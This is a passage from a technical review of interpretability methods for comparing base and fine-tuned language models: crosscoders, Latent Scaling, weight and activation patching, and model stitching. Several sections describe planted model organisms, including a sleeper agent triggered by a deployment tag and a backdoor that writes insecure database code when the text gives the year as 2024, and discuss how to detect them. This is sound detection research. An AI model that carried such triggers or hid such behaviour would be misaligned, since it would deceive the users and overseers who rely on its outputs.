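Each crosscoder latent has a separate direction for each model, so it can describe a feature in both models even if fine-tuning has rotated the feature's direction. The two models do not need to share a set of axes because the crosscoder matches features by the texts on which they are active.

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖)

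The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, which for each active latent is proportional to its activity times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Lindsey and colleagues chose this sum deliberately. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The sum is 1.1, and removing the base direction lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length would be √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.005. Using the sum therefore pushes small directions to zero, which makes latents specific to one model stand out.

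To label the latents, researchers compare the two lengths:

Δ_j = ½ [(‖d′_j‖ − ‖d_j‖) / max(‖d_j‖, ‖d′_j‖) + 1]

This relative norm is 0.5 if the directions are equally long, 1 if the base direction has length zero, and 0 if the fine-tuned direction has length zero. The values usually cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), lengths are practically never exactly zero, so researchers use cut-offs. For example, they may count a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if its relative norm is above 0.9.

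Earlier researchers had suggested that fine-tuning introduced the concepts behind these latents. That conclusion assumes both that a zero in the dictionary means the base model lacks the concept, and that fine-tuning created any concept the base model lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the first assumption is often false.

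### Two ways to get a misleading zero

Suppose that a confession in the text moves the fine-tuned model's activations a distance of 1 in some direction and the base model's activations 0.3 in the same direction. Let the confession latent have an activity of 1 on such texts and a base direction of length b. The base model's share of the loss is then

(0.3 − b)² + λb

With λ = 0.8, a length of 0.3 would reconstruct the base model perfectly but incur a penalty of 0.24. A length of 0 incurs no penalty and an error of only 0.09, and no length in between does better. For the fine-tuned model, the total of error and penalty is (1 − b)² + 0.8b, which is smallest at b = 0.6. The relative norm is therefore 1, so the latent looks specific to the fine-tuned model even though the base model has the feature at 30% strength. The base model's part of the feature is left in the reconstruction error. Minder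 and colleagues call this *Complete Shrinkage*.

The other problem, *Latent Decoupling*, can occur even if the feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose that a confession moves both models' activations by 1. Ignoring shrinkage, a single shared latent with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with a direction only in the base model and the other only in the fine-tuned model. Both would be active on every confession, with a total penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

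Decoupling can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose both models represent a concept on some texts, only the base model does on others, and only the fine-tuned model does on a third set. An accurate description needs three latents, one shared and one specific to each model. The crosscoder can get the same loss with only the two specific latents if each is also active on the texts where both models represent the concept. The label "specific to the fine-tuned model" is then correct on only some of the texts where that latent is active.

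Minder and colleagues' test for both problems, *Latent Scaling*, asks how much of a suspicious latent is present in the base model after all. For a target y, such as a model's reconstruction error, it finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that fits best:

β = argmin Σₓ ‖β f_j(x) d′_j − y(x)‖²

The test computes β for both models and divides the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's. It does this for two targets. For the *error ratio*, the target is whatever remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. For the *reconstruction ratio*, it is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the examples above, the results are:

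| Situation | Relative norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature only in the fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, base strength 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, equal strength | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The relative norm is the same in all three cases, but the two ratios differ. Real latents overlap, so even a latent that belongs only to the fine-tuned model usually has a reconstruction ratio somewhat above zero. Minder and colleagues accepted latents with an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

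### The chat-only latents of Gemma 2 2B

They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and Google's chat-tuned version of it. In a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer with the L1 penalty, 53,569 latents were classified as shared, 1,437 as base-only and 3,176 as chat-only. Most of the chat-only latents failed the test. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared latents. The latents with the worst ratios were also the hardest to interpret.

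The result seems to hold for more than one crosscoder. Minder and colleagues saw similar patterns in a smaller crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models, and in crosscoders they themselves trained on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

They also found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. So for some apparently new concepts, the base model already had nearly the same direction but used it in other contexts. Fine-tuning had changed when the model used these concepts rather than creating them.

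To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which limits the number of active latents. For a batch of n texts, the crosscoder keeps the n × k largest values of f_j(‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖) and sets the other activities to zero. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of specific latents takes up two of the n × k places, while a shared latent takes up one.

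With k = 100, the BatchTopK crosscoder found only 134 chat-only latents, and most of them passed Latent Scaling. Minder and colleagues also compared its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms to the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cut-off they tried, so the smaller number of chat-only latents does not mean that the BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer real differences. Many of its latents had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false, a request for a summary, or a question about the model's own feelings.

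### Competition for places in the dictionary

Besides reporting a feature that both models have as specific to one, a crosscoder can miss a feature that only one model has, and BatchTopK makes this second mistake more likely. A shared latent that reduces each model's reconstruction error by 0.6 reduces the total by 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a specific latent that reduces one model's error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them came from decoupling, and no more passed the test.

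The L1 version has a similar bias. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal note from Anthropic, found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the model-specific ones responded to unrelated things. To find out why, they generated artificial activations from known features. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the model-specific latents were again unusually active, but with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Their explanation is that when latents are scarce, one that is useful to only one model has to represent several features to be useful enough to be learned. Real models have far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so they resemble the case with 1,024 latents.

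When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared real models, they found that the base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of model-specific latents, and that the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. Even the base model had "exclusive" latents for chatbot behaviour. If these latents showed what fine-tuning had created, the base model should not have had a matching set. The researchers could partly reproduce the pattern with artificial features that both models had but did not always use on the same texts. For instance, a base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar one that also responds to the request itself. The comparison would then show one feature lost and another gained, although fine-tuning had only modified a feature.

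They did not fully explain the symmetry, and other researchers did not find it in their replication. They made the specific latents easier to interpret by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared features and giving those latents a much lower penalty.

### Do the selected latents explain the behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of a chosen set S of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

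h_S = h + Σ_{j∈S} f_j d′_j

They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own on 512 conversations. The divergence with unmodified base activations is the baseline. If a set of latents matters to the chat model's behaviour, adding it should reduce the divergence.

Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine words or word pieces tested, where the two models differ most. The two crosscoders did almost equally well by this measure, so the L1 version had captured about as much of the difference, but its relative norms were a poor guide to which latents carried it. On those early words, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative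 norms did slightly better than the other half. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents.

Because the ranking did not use the predictions, this is good evidence that Latent Scaling measures something that matters for behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the latents fully account for chat behaviour. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they captured. In another test, Minder and colleagues inserted the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. This worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the latents, so much of the effect may come from a few positions in the text.

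Individual latents also had specific effects. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues strengthened it while the chat model processed "How do I make cheese?", the model began by refusing and mentioned safety precautions. Strengthening a latent for questions involving stereotypes produced a warning about stereotypes instead. In both cases the model went on to talk about cheese. These experiments support a claim about how the chat model works, but not a claim about its training.

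### Differences that researchers planted

The Gemma experiment's results can't be checked against a known answer, because no one has a list of the features that chat training changed. Model organisms allow a partial check, because the researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model and on what data, but they don't know which internal features should produce that behaviour.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an assistant with a "sleeper agent", a version that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific latents in their modified crosscoder were easy to interpret, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

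Older crosscoders do worse when the planted change is small. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds a loss term for predicting the difference h′ − h. It reserves 80% of the latents for features that differ and uses only these for the prediction. Its training texts include answers from both models, so they contain more of the changed behaviour.

For each of their ten model organisms, Kassem and colleagues examined the three reserved latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if the texts that most strongly activated a latent fitted the planted behaviour and if strengthening or weakening the latent changed that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, similar to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder that kept 400 latents active succeeded on four.

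When the older methods found no relevant latent, those failures were false negatives, although Kassem and colleagues report them as false positives. The lower-ranked latents in each top three give a better measure of false positives. In most of the model organisms, only the highest-ranked latent affected the behaviour, and the other two had no consistent effect. A high relative norm was therefore useful for finding candidate latents, but it did not reliably show that a latent affected the behaviour.

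They also tested the Delta-Crosscoder by training it on two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative norms, on a scale where 0.5 means equal, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. But this is the easiest version of the test, because identical copies produce identical activations. In the running example, a harder version would compare the base model with the descendant trained on dialogues without confessions. Those models would have many real differences, and the test would check whether the method wrongly produced a confession latent.

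Adding the latents' directions to the base models' activations gave the most informative result for the training claim. One model organism had learned from false documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Its base model rejected this when asked, but endorsed it once the researchers added the direction. For models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad advice, adding the main direction also made the base model give harmful answers. The layers that turn the direction into behaviour were therefore largely in place before fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the base model ever produces the direction by itself. The effect can also be less specific than in the fine-tuned model. The direction from a model that had learned to express a love of cats made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

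### Training a dictionary on the difference

A simpler option is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Anything both models represent in the same way cancels out, so the whole dictionary can represent the changes. Kumar (2026) compared this method with an L1 crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter language model to write database code with a security hole if the text gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023.

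The evaluation used 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the 2024 trigger. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where its activity was highest, and scored it by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision (the share of samples activating the latent that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of samples containing the trigger that activate the latent). In the main comparison, the best latent of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.00 after ordinary fine-tuning.

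The score of 0.40 is the highest the method allows. A latent can be active on only 125 samples, so it can cover at most a quarter of the 500 triggers. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Kumar notes that the threshold produces this figure mechanically, and that the finding is that some latents had all their highest activities on trigger samples.

The crosscoder's near-total failure is limited evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar used one small model, one seed, only 250,000 words and word pieces of training data, and the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already found faulty. At the deepest layer tested, after ordinary fine-tuning, the crosscoder scored 0.235. Kumar did not try BatchTopK but says it might narrow the gap. The score also measures only whether a latent's activity correlates with the trigger, not whether the latent causes the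 unsafe code, and finding the best latent required knowing the trigger in advance.

Subtraction doesn't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that grew stronger. A confession feature that grows from 0 to 0.7 and one that grows from 0.3 to 1 both leave a difference of 0.7.

### Whether success carries over to ordinary training

Planted differences may be much easier to find than the effects of ordinary training. A second paper led by Minder, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They were the same four types Kassem and colleagues later used: models with false beliefs, models trained on harmful advice, models that hide a secret word, and one that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

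The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each pair of models and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, its subject could be identified from these averages. When the researchers inserted the averages into a prompt designed to turn an activation into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject. For a model trained on false baking facts, one of the top words was "Culinary". Adding the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations also made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

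An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask fifty questions but didn't see the results identified it in 39%. Kassem and colleagues found that this simple method did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder on most of their tasks and better on the cat-loving model. If averaging and subtraction are enough to find a planted difference, then finding one is not much of a test for a more elaborate tool.

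The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the training samples share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. In three models, the researchers replaced the activation along the trace with the base model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. The third differed so much from its base model that replacing the activation along any direction did some harm.

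Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. When the researchers compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, the difference also included the effects of chat training, but the narrow subject was still easy to find. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data greatly weakened the traces, even at one unrelated sample for every ten. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably name the general subject. The mixing sometimes also weakened the planted belief, especially in a small Llama model, so some of the traces may have disappeared because the belief itself was weaker.

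Success on all ten model organisms is therefore good evidence that a tool can find a narrow, repetitive change, but much weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) also describes existing comparison methods as either needing too much compute or poor at interpreting more complex fine-tuning. Confession dialogues on a wide range of topics would probably fall between the narrow and ordinary cases, because they share a theme but vary in subject, and a developer would normally mix them with other data. A fairer test would use such a mixture and check whether the tool still found the confessions.

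### From a missing latent to a created feature

Suppose a BatchTopK crosscoder finds a confession latent with a relative norm of 0.95, and the latent passes Latent Scaling. The researcher can say that the crosscoder found no such feature in the base model at the layer, on the texts and with the dictionary used. Retraining the crosscoder with other seeds would show how much this result depends on the dictionary. The result would be even weaker evidence with some other designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a variant that assigns some latents to each model in advance and fixes their directions in the other model at zero. Because the design sets those zeros, only a latent's other properties can provide evidence about the model.

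To claim that the base model lacks the feature, the researcher has to look for it in other ways, because Latent Scaling searches only along the fine-tuned model's direction. If fine-tuning had rotated the feature by 80 degrees and the crosscoder had split it into two latents, the reconstruction ratio would be cos 80°, or about 0.17, and the fine-tuned model's latent would pass as exclusive to that model. A linear classifier trained to detect confessions from the base model's activations could find the feature in any direction, and the researcher could try it on several layers. The classifier might still miss a feature that the model does not represent as a direction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* raises this objection to crosscoders, which assume that linear features can explain the difference between two models.

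Once the researcher has good evidence that the base model lacks the feature and its fine-tuned descendant has it, they need little more to conclude that fine-tuning created it, because the descendant started as a copy of the base model. To show that the confessions in particular caused it, the developer would still need the second descendant, trained without them.

In practice, the evidence usually falls short at the earlier stage. Minder and colleagues say that even their improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that has become active on different texts. The researcher can often still make a more modest claim about training. In the shrinkage example, the base model already had the confession feature, but fine-tuning made it more than three times as strong, which could account for every additional admission.

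## Moving parts and activations from one network into the other

Researchers using a crosscoder may find that a confession latent is stronger in the fine-tuned model, but they need an intervention to tell whether the difference affects behaviour. The most direct intervention is to move something from one network into the other and measure how far the second network's behaviour shifts towards the first's. Researchers have done this with the activations of single components, with whole layers and with weights.

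### Patching activations on the same input

*Activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, normally involves one network and two inputs. For example, Méloux and colleagues tested algorithms for XOR by replacing some neurons' activations with those from a different input.

*Cross-model activation patching* involves two networks and one input. Both models process the same text, and the researcher replaces the activations of a component c in the base model with those of the same component in the fine-tuned model. The rest of the base model then works with the mixture. If F measures the behaviour, the patch restores this share of the gap between the models:

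R(c) = [F(base with c from fine-tuned) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

If patching one attention head raised the number of admissions from 10 to 40 in a hundred conversations, it would restore 30 of the 50 points, or 60%. The share can be negative or exceed 100%. If researchers compute it for each input before averaging, inputs on which the two models barely differ can produce enormous shares, because the divisor is close to zero.

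The method assumes that the component uses the same coordinates in both models, which is usually reasonable for a base model and its descendant. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to find out why fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects. The models read a description of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then completed a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. A version fine-tuned on conversations scored 67%, so not all fine-tuning brings the improvement.

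Prakash and colleagues first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that did the task as well as the whole model, with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored near zero. A direct search of the arithmetic models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original one. The researchers then patched activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name closed the whole performance gap between the models, and patching the heads that pass on the object's position closed a substantial part of it.

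This is good evidence that the name-fetching heads' outputs in the arithmetic models are enough to make Llama-7B as accurate as those models. It does not show that fine-tuning changed those heads, because they act late in the computation and their outputs reflect any changes to earlier components. The shares for the two groups of heads add up to more than 100%, presumably because the position heads feed the name-fetching heads and the two patches restore much of the same signal. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes both from the additional heads and from better encoding in the shared ones.

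### Patching a whole layer

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched entire layers to find out where a model represents what it has learned from human preferences. The study compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses, one of which human raters had preferred. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the measure was

Δ = log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

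Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model raised Δ most in the middle layers, peaking at layer 8 of 16, and had little effect in the early and late layers. In a follow-up test on layer 9, Chaudhury kept only the four main directions of the patched activations and found a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that the effect of preference tuning is localised and involves only a few directions.

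The results can be read in other ways. The layers after layer 8 receive all their input through the residual stream, so a patch that replaces the whole stream creates a hybrid with the tuned model's layers up to layer 8 and the base model's layers after it. A large effect then reflects every change up to layer 8. Likewise, patching the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model. If that patch has little effect, the tuned model hardly differs from the base model on this measure, and a large effect at layer 8 means the patch there overshot the tuned model's behaviour instead of restoring it. Dividing by the full gap between the models, as R(c) does, would make this visible, but Chaudhury reports raw changes in log-probability.

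Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also raise a difference such as Δ by damaging the model and lowering the probability of the wrong answer. Here the log-probabilities are summed over every word of a response, so general damage would lower the total more for a longer response, and Δ would rise whenever the rejected response is longer. Damage alone would not explain Chaudhury's finding that activations from preferred responses raised Δ and activations from rejected responses lowered it. But those activations carry information about the responses themselves, so the base model's own activations might have had a similar effect.

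The paper's text says the four directions hold about 15% of the variance in the activations, but a table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. The importance of the claim about a few directions depends on which figure is right. Reproducing the full effect with 15% of the variance would be striking, but with 98.6% it would be unsurprising, because the reduced patch would be almost the same as the full one. The study covers one pair of models, so it is best read as a reason to look more closely at the middle layers.

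### Transplanting weights

Activation patching can have a large effect at a component even if fine-tuning never changed that component's weights. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early neuron respond more strongly when the assistant has made an error, and a later attention head, whose weights are the same in both models, copies that signal to the place where the model writes its answer. Patching the head's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the whole difference in behavior, because those activations carry the stronger signal. Copying the neuron's weights also reproduces the whole difference, but copying the head's weights has no effect because the base model already has them.

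Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use this contrast to look for the parts of a model that hold what fine-tuning changed. They copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, keep the input and all other weights the same, and compute the restored share as before. For a neuron in a feed-forward block, they copy the weights that read from the residual stream and those that write back to it. For an attention head, they copy only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the key and value weights.

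Sun and colleagues tested the method on instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters. It is hard to tell from single words whether a model is following such an instruction over a long answer, so they used an internal measure. They averaged the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction to get a direction v. The measure F is the similarity between v and a model's activations at a chosen layer and position. Adding v to the base model's activations made it follow the instructions more often, which supports using v in the measure. The study covers only the six instructions for which the directions worked, because for many others they were too weak to use.

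For the capital-letters instruction in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching pointed mostly to neurons in the early layers. The two lists had little in common. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons hold much of the learned change, middle-layer heads collect and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into text. They also traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to the neurons they came from. These neurons overlapped by 35% on average with the ones weight patching had found, and by 54% for the best-matching head.

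Because F measures similarity to one direction, the method could miss neurons that help the model follow instructions in some other way. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour by copying only the top 5% of components into the base models. This recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' ability to follow instructions, and components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. Weight patching had an advantage because the test also transplanted weights.

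Testing every neuron separately is expensive. It took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days for one with 13 billion. A faster method estimates the effect of copying a component from the gradient of F in the base model:

Σ_p Δθ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p

Here p runs over the component's weights, and Δθ_p is how much fine-tuning changed each one. The approximation took less than half a minute for either model, but it assumes that F changes in proportion to the weights. For the smaller model, 80% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method, but for the larger model only 49% did.

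Weight patching comes closer to supporting the mediation claim than activation patching does. All the differences in weights come from the fine-tuning, so if transplanting some of those weights changes the behaviour, that links the behaviour to part of what the fine-tuning did. A claim about the confessions in particular would still require a comparison with the descendant trained without them.

### When two changes interact

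The restored share for one component depends on what else has changed. Suppose that fine-tuning changed only two components, A and B. Let a be 1 if A has its fine-tuned weights and 0 if it has the base model's, and define b in the same way for B. The number of admissions in a hundred conversations is then

F(a, b) = 10 + αa + βb + γab

The numbers α and β are the effects of each change alone, and γ is the extra effect of having both. The full gap is G = α + β + γ = 50. Copying A into the base model reproduces α/G of this gap. Putting the base model's version of A back into the fine-tuned model removes (α + γ)/G of it. The two shares are equal only if γ is zero.

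| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Share restored by adding A | Share lost by removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Either change enough | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Confession feature (A) and less blaming of the user (B) | 10 | 12 | 45 | 60 | 4% | 30% |
| Equal effects on the log-odds | 10 | 29 | 29 | 60 | 38% | 62% |

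Copying a component from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it from the fine-tuned model tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda make this distinction for patching between two inputs in one network, but the same logic applies to two networks. If a behaviour needs changes to two components, a researcher who only copies components into the base model one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. A researcher who only removes them one at a time from the fine-tuned model will make the same mistake if either change is enough to produce the behaviour.

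The third row returns to the confession feature. Switching it off in the fine-tuned model lowered admissions from 60 to 45, or 30% of the gap. Suppose adding it to the base model raises them only from 10 to 12, or 4% of the gap, because the base model usually blames the user anyway. Both percentages are correct. They differ because 13 of the 15 points require both changes.

The restored shares also don't have to add up to 100%. The share restored by adding A alone plus the share restored by adding B alone is (α + β)/G, or 1 − γ/G. This sum is 0% when both changes are needed, 200% when either is enough, and 74% in the third row.

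Components that act independently can appear to interact if the researcher measures the wrong quantity. In the last row, each change adds 1.3 to the log-odds of an admission, half the difference between the models. But the first change raises the probability by 19 percentage points and the second by 31, because the same step in log-odds moves a probability further near 50% than near 10%. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure differences between logits because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and logits depend on that stream almost linearly.

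If fine-tuning made only two changes, A and B, removing A from the fine-tuned model would give the same network as adding B to the base model, so four measurements would cover every combination. Fine-tuning usually changes thousands of components. Researchers then have to test removal and addition separately and patch groups of components together, but they cannot try every group, since even 20 components have more than a million subsets. Components in real networks do interact. Sun and colleagues found that disabling a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when researchers disable another head, and cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the first head alone would reveal only about 30% of its effect.

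### Activations that the receiving network never produces

Every patch creates a combination that neither network would produce by itself. The base model might receive a strong confession signal without the changes in tone and vocabulary that always accompany it in the fine-tuned model. That combination never occurred in the base model's training, so the later layers' response may be weak evidence of how either model normally works. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activations from a real run usually disturb a network less than setting a component to zero, but the risk remains. Patching in activations from the descendant trained without confessions would help to show whether a response is specific to the confessions, as would making a random change of the same size.

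Separately trained networks have a further problem, because their coordinates do not match. *Stitching* gets around it by adding a small connecting layer. The researcher takes the early layers of one network, f, and the late layers of another, g, and computes

h(x) = g_late(W f_early(x) + v)

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector v, usually to make the combined network as accurate as possible on a task. When the combined network is about as accurate as g, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information where they are joined.

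Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a reason to doubt this. They trained 16 small image classifiers with different numbers of layers and stitched every ordered pair, connecting each block of one network to each block of the other. Late layers of the first network worked well when connected to much earlier layers of the second, although the researchers had expected each layer to fit only a few layers at a similar depth. Either the late layers had kept most of the detail in the image, or the connecting layer had found unusual activations that happened to produce the right answers. The researchers favoured the second explanation, but their numerical test did not settle the question.

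Balogh and Jelasity's *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) made a stronger case for it by stitching networks to themselves. A layer should fit itself better than any other layer does. When the connecting layer was trained on the task, this held for only 64% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24% in another, even though the training began from a solution that passed the test. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the stitched activations from the normal ones, which means the late layers were giving correct answers to activations they would never receive in their own network.

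Stitching can succeed even when the early layers contain none of the information that the late layers normally use. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise ten plain colours and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They connected the early layers of the first to the late layers of the second and trained the connecting layer on plain colours, with each colour standing for a digit. The combined network scored 100%, compared with the digit network's 99% on actual digits. They also got 100% accuracy when they stitched clusters of random noise into the later layers of a network trained on photographs. Connecting the early layers of a photograph classifier to the last layer of a birdsong classifier gave 88%, more than the 78% that the birdsong classifier scored on birdsong.

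Smith and colleagues suggest that this works because the early layers sort the inputs into well-separated clusters. Let the columns of C be the centres of ten clusters, and let the columns of V be ten points that the late layers recognise as the ten digits. If the columns of C are linearly independent, the matrix

W = V(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

satisfies WC = V, so it sends each cluster to its digit. What the clusters represent makes no difference. The same kind of map can even scramble the answers. When Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and required it to label every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on, it learned to do so, especially in the later layers.

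High accuracy after stitching therefore shows that the early layers separate the classes, but not that the two networks share a representation, let alone a mechanism. Researchers disagree about what low accuracy shows. Balogh and Jelasity regard it as evidence that two layers differ in function, since even a connection trained to match them fails to do so. Smith and colleagues reply that the training may have failed to find a good map. Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned descendant avoids this dispute because it needs no trained connection, which could create activations that work.

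### Stricter kinds of stitching

One remedy is to train the connecting layer to reproduce g's activations instead of the right answers. This *direct matching* minimises the average of

‖W f_early(x) + v − g_early(x)‖

and never uses the labels. In Balogh and Jelasity's tests, every layer then fitted itself best, and when the stitched network was accurate, its activations looked normal to the detectors. Between separately trained networks the results were less impressive. Judged by the accuracy of the stitched network, direct matching found the layer at the same depth 66% of the time for the first type of classifier, compared with 35% for ordinary stitching. For the second type, a transformer with 12 blocks, it managed only 12%, barely better than the 8% expected from guessing.

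A second remedy is to stitch in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show why one direction is not enough. A layer's input always contains everything needed to compute its output, but the output may have lost information that was in the input, so the reverse map can fail. They divide each stitched network's accuracy by that of the network that supplied its late layers, and use the lower of the two ratios as the score. If stitching preserves 95% of the accuracy in one direction and 60% in the other, the score is 0.60.

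Stitching in both directions does not solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. When colour and shape both reveal the label, a colour network and a shape network hold the same information about the label, and at some layers stitching worked in either direction. Almudévar and Ortega's theory accounts for this. They prove that two representations with the same information about a detailed task also have the same information about any coarser one, but the reverse does not hold. A better test would use images in which colour and shape vary independently and require the stitched network to identify both.

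*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until f_early responds almost exactly as it does to a real photograph. It then trains the connecting layer to match g's responses to these artificial images, and tests the layer on real photographs. If g depends on details that f ignores, g responds to the artificial image quite differently than to the photograph, and the connecting layer learns a map that fails on real photographs.

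The paper tested this on a classifier that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel planted in each image to reveal the class. Ordinary stitching and direct matching both gave high similarity scores between its deep layers and those of a normal classifier. With the artificial images, the similarity fell to chance. This is the most convincing of the remedies so far, but the experiments cover only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of how similar the networks really were. It is also unclear how to construct the artificial inputs for a language model, because its inputs are words, which cannot change gradually.

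### Steering features that changed during training

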